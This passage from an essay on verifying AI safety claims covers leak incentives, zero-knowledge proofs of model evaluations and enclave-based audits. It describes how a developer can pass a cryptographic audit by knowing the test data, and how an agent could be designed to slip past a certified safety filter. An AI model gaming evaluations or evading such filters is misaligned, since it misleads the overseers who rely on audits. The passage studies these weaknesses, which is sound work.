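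The news that a solution exists can be worth more than any technical hint. Suppose a research group thinks there is a 10% chance that a much cheaper attack exists. A search would cost $2 million and, if the attack exists, would have a 50% chance of finding it and bringing in $10 million. The expected return is 0.1 × 0.5 × $10 million = $500,000, which is less than the cost, so the group doesn't search. After a credible announcement that the attack exists, the expected return rises to 0.5 × $10 million = $5 million, so the group searches.

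The news also keeps people searching. Without it, a failed attempt would have lowered the group's belief in the attack from 10% to about 5%, and the group would probably have given up. After the announcement, a failure only means that the group should try another way.

It isn't possible to say how much each leak contributed in Google's case. Schrottenloher compares his results with Google's figures throughout his paper, so the announcement at least gave him a target. The technique was already public, so someone might have applied it to elliptic curves without the announcement, though perhaps much later.

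A secret design for an agent would be exposed in the same ways. Its developers will probably have published earlier papers, and once they proved that the design works, every rival would know the goal is reachable. But delaying rivals would matter more here, because a rival with enough computing power could start building the agent as soon as it learned the design, while someone who learns the quantum circuits still has to wait for a quantum computer.

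### Finding a statement to prove

Google could prove its claim because adding two points has one right answer, so a program can mark each test. The claim "this agent is safe" has no similar test, because the same action may be routine in one company and disastrous in another, and experts often disagree about which it is.

An agent would also need far more tests. Google needed its circuit to be right 99% of the time, but an agent that causes a catastrophe in 1% of its tasks is useless. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million with the same confidence would take about 90 million tests without a failure. Google could also draw its inputs at random, but people will look for the rare input that makes an agent fail, and random tests are unlikely to include it.

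A laboratory could prove the narrower claim that a particular predictor returned "not dangerous" for a particular hidden design. It would first publish cryptographic commitments to both, so that it couldn't swap either one later. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a system that proves a language model produced a given output without revealing the model's parameters. Such a proof shows that the laboratory ran the predictor correctly, but not that the predictor's verdict was right.

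These proofs are still too expensive for the largest models. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of methods for governing AI systems in use, puts their cost orders of magnitude above what is commercially viable. None of the four vendors it covers offers them. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for models with tens of billions of parameters.

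A proof can also make a verdict leak more, because a rival no longer has to wonder whether it is true. Among the thousand designs, an accurate warning raises the chance that a design works from 2% to 91%. Suppose the rival thinks it equally likely that the operator is bluffing and hands out the same number of warnings at random. A warning then raises the chance to only

0.5 × 91% + 0.5 × 2% ≈ 46%

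A proof that the warning is real brings it back to 91%. A zero-knowledge proof hides everything except the statement being proved, so the operator has to choose a statement that is safe to reveal. One candidate is that the design's conditional risk (its risk if it works) is below 1%.

### What proofs of model evaluations certify

Recent work on AI models mostly proves test results. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), for example, the public statement includes the test texts, a claimed score and a commitment to the model's weights. The proof shows that the hidden weights produce that score on those texts.

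A correct score on fixed test data may be a poor guide to performance on other data. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a developer who knows the test data in advance can get a model through a cryptographically sound audit even though the model behaves badly on new data of the same kind. They propose testing on data that are independent of the model and its training. In a safety audit, the developer should therefore commit to the model before the auditor draws the tests.

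Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, examine claims about averages over such fresh data, including the share of a model's answers that are harmless. They aim to reduce the work of an auditor who can question the model directly. Measuring the share to within one percentage point takes on the order of 10,000 scored answers. In the simplest version, the developer scores them all and the auditor rescores a small random sample. A developer who exaggerates the average by one percentage point has to falsify at least 1% of the scores, so an auditor who rescores 300 answers has about a 95% chance of finding a false one.

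This works less well if the two sides judge answers differently. The method of Couteau and colleagues requires a margin between claims the auditor should accept and claims she should reject, and that margin must be more than twice the rate at which the two sides disagree. If they give opposite scores to 2% of the answers, the margin must exceed four percentage points. That is far too coarse for a laboratory that can't accept a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, though it may be fine for comparing chatbots.

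Other systems rely on special hardware instead of mathematical proofs, which makes them practical to use now. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory, so even the computer's owner can't look inside. It also signs a fingerprint of the software it runs. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) used an enclave to prove that an agent's answers had passed through a particular safety filter. The system slowed answers by about a third. But the filter they tested for harmful content caught only 54% of unsafe examples, and a developer could deliberately design an agent to get around it. Jin and colleagues warn against presenting such a proof as proof of safety.

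*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, November 2026) describes a test of Google's model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite using harmful prompts that had never been given to any model. Google and the evaluators put the model and the prompts into an enclave, which let the evaluators run the test without receiving the model's weights or showing Google the prompts. A laboratory and the operator of a predictor could use an enclave in the same way to test a secret design and release only the verdict.

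An enclave is safe only if the chip's manufacturer and the cloud provider don't work together to break it. In this test, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and supplied the service that verified the enclave's signature. Some of the model's code was also proprietary, and the evaluators could not inspect all of it. They knew this and accepted the arrangement, so they still had to place some trust in Google, the company they were keeping the prompts from.
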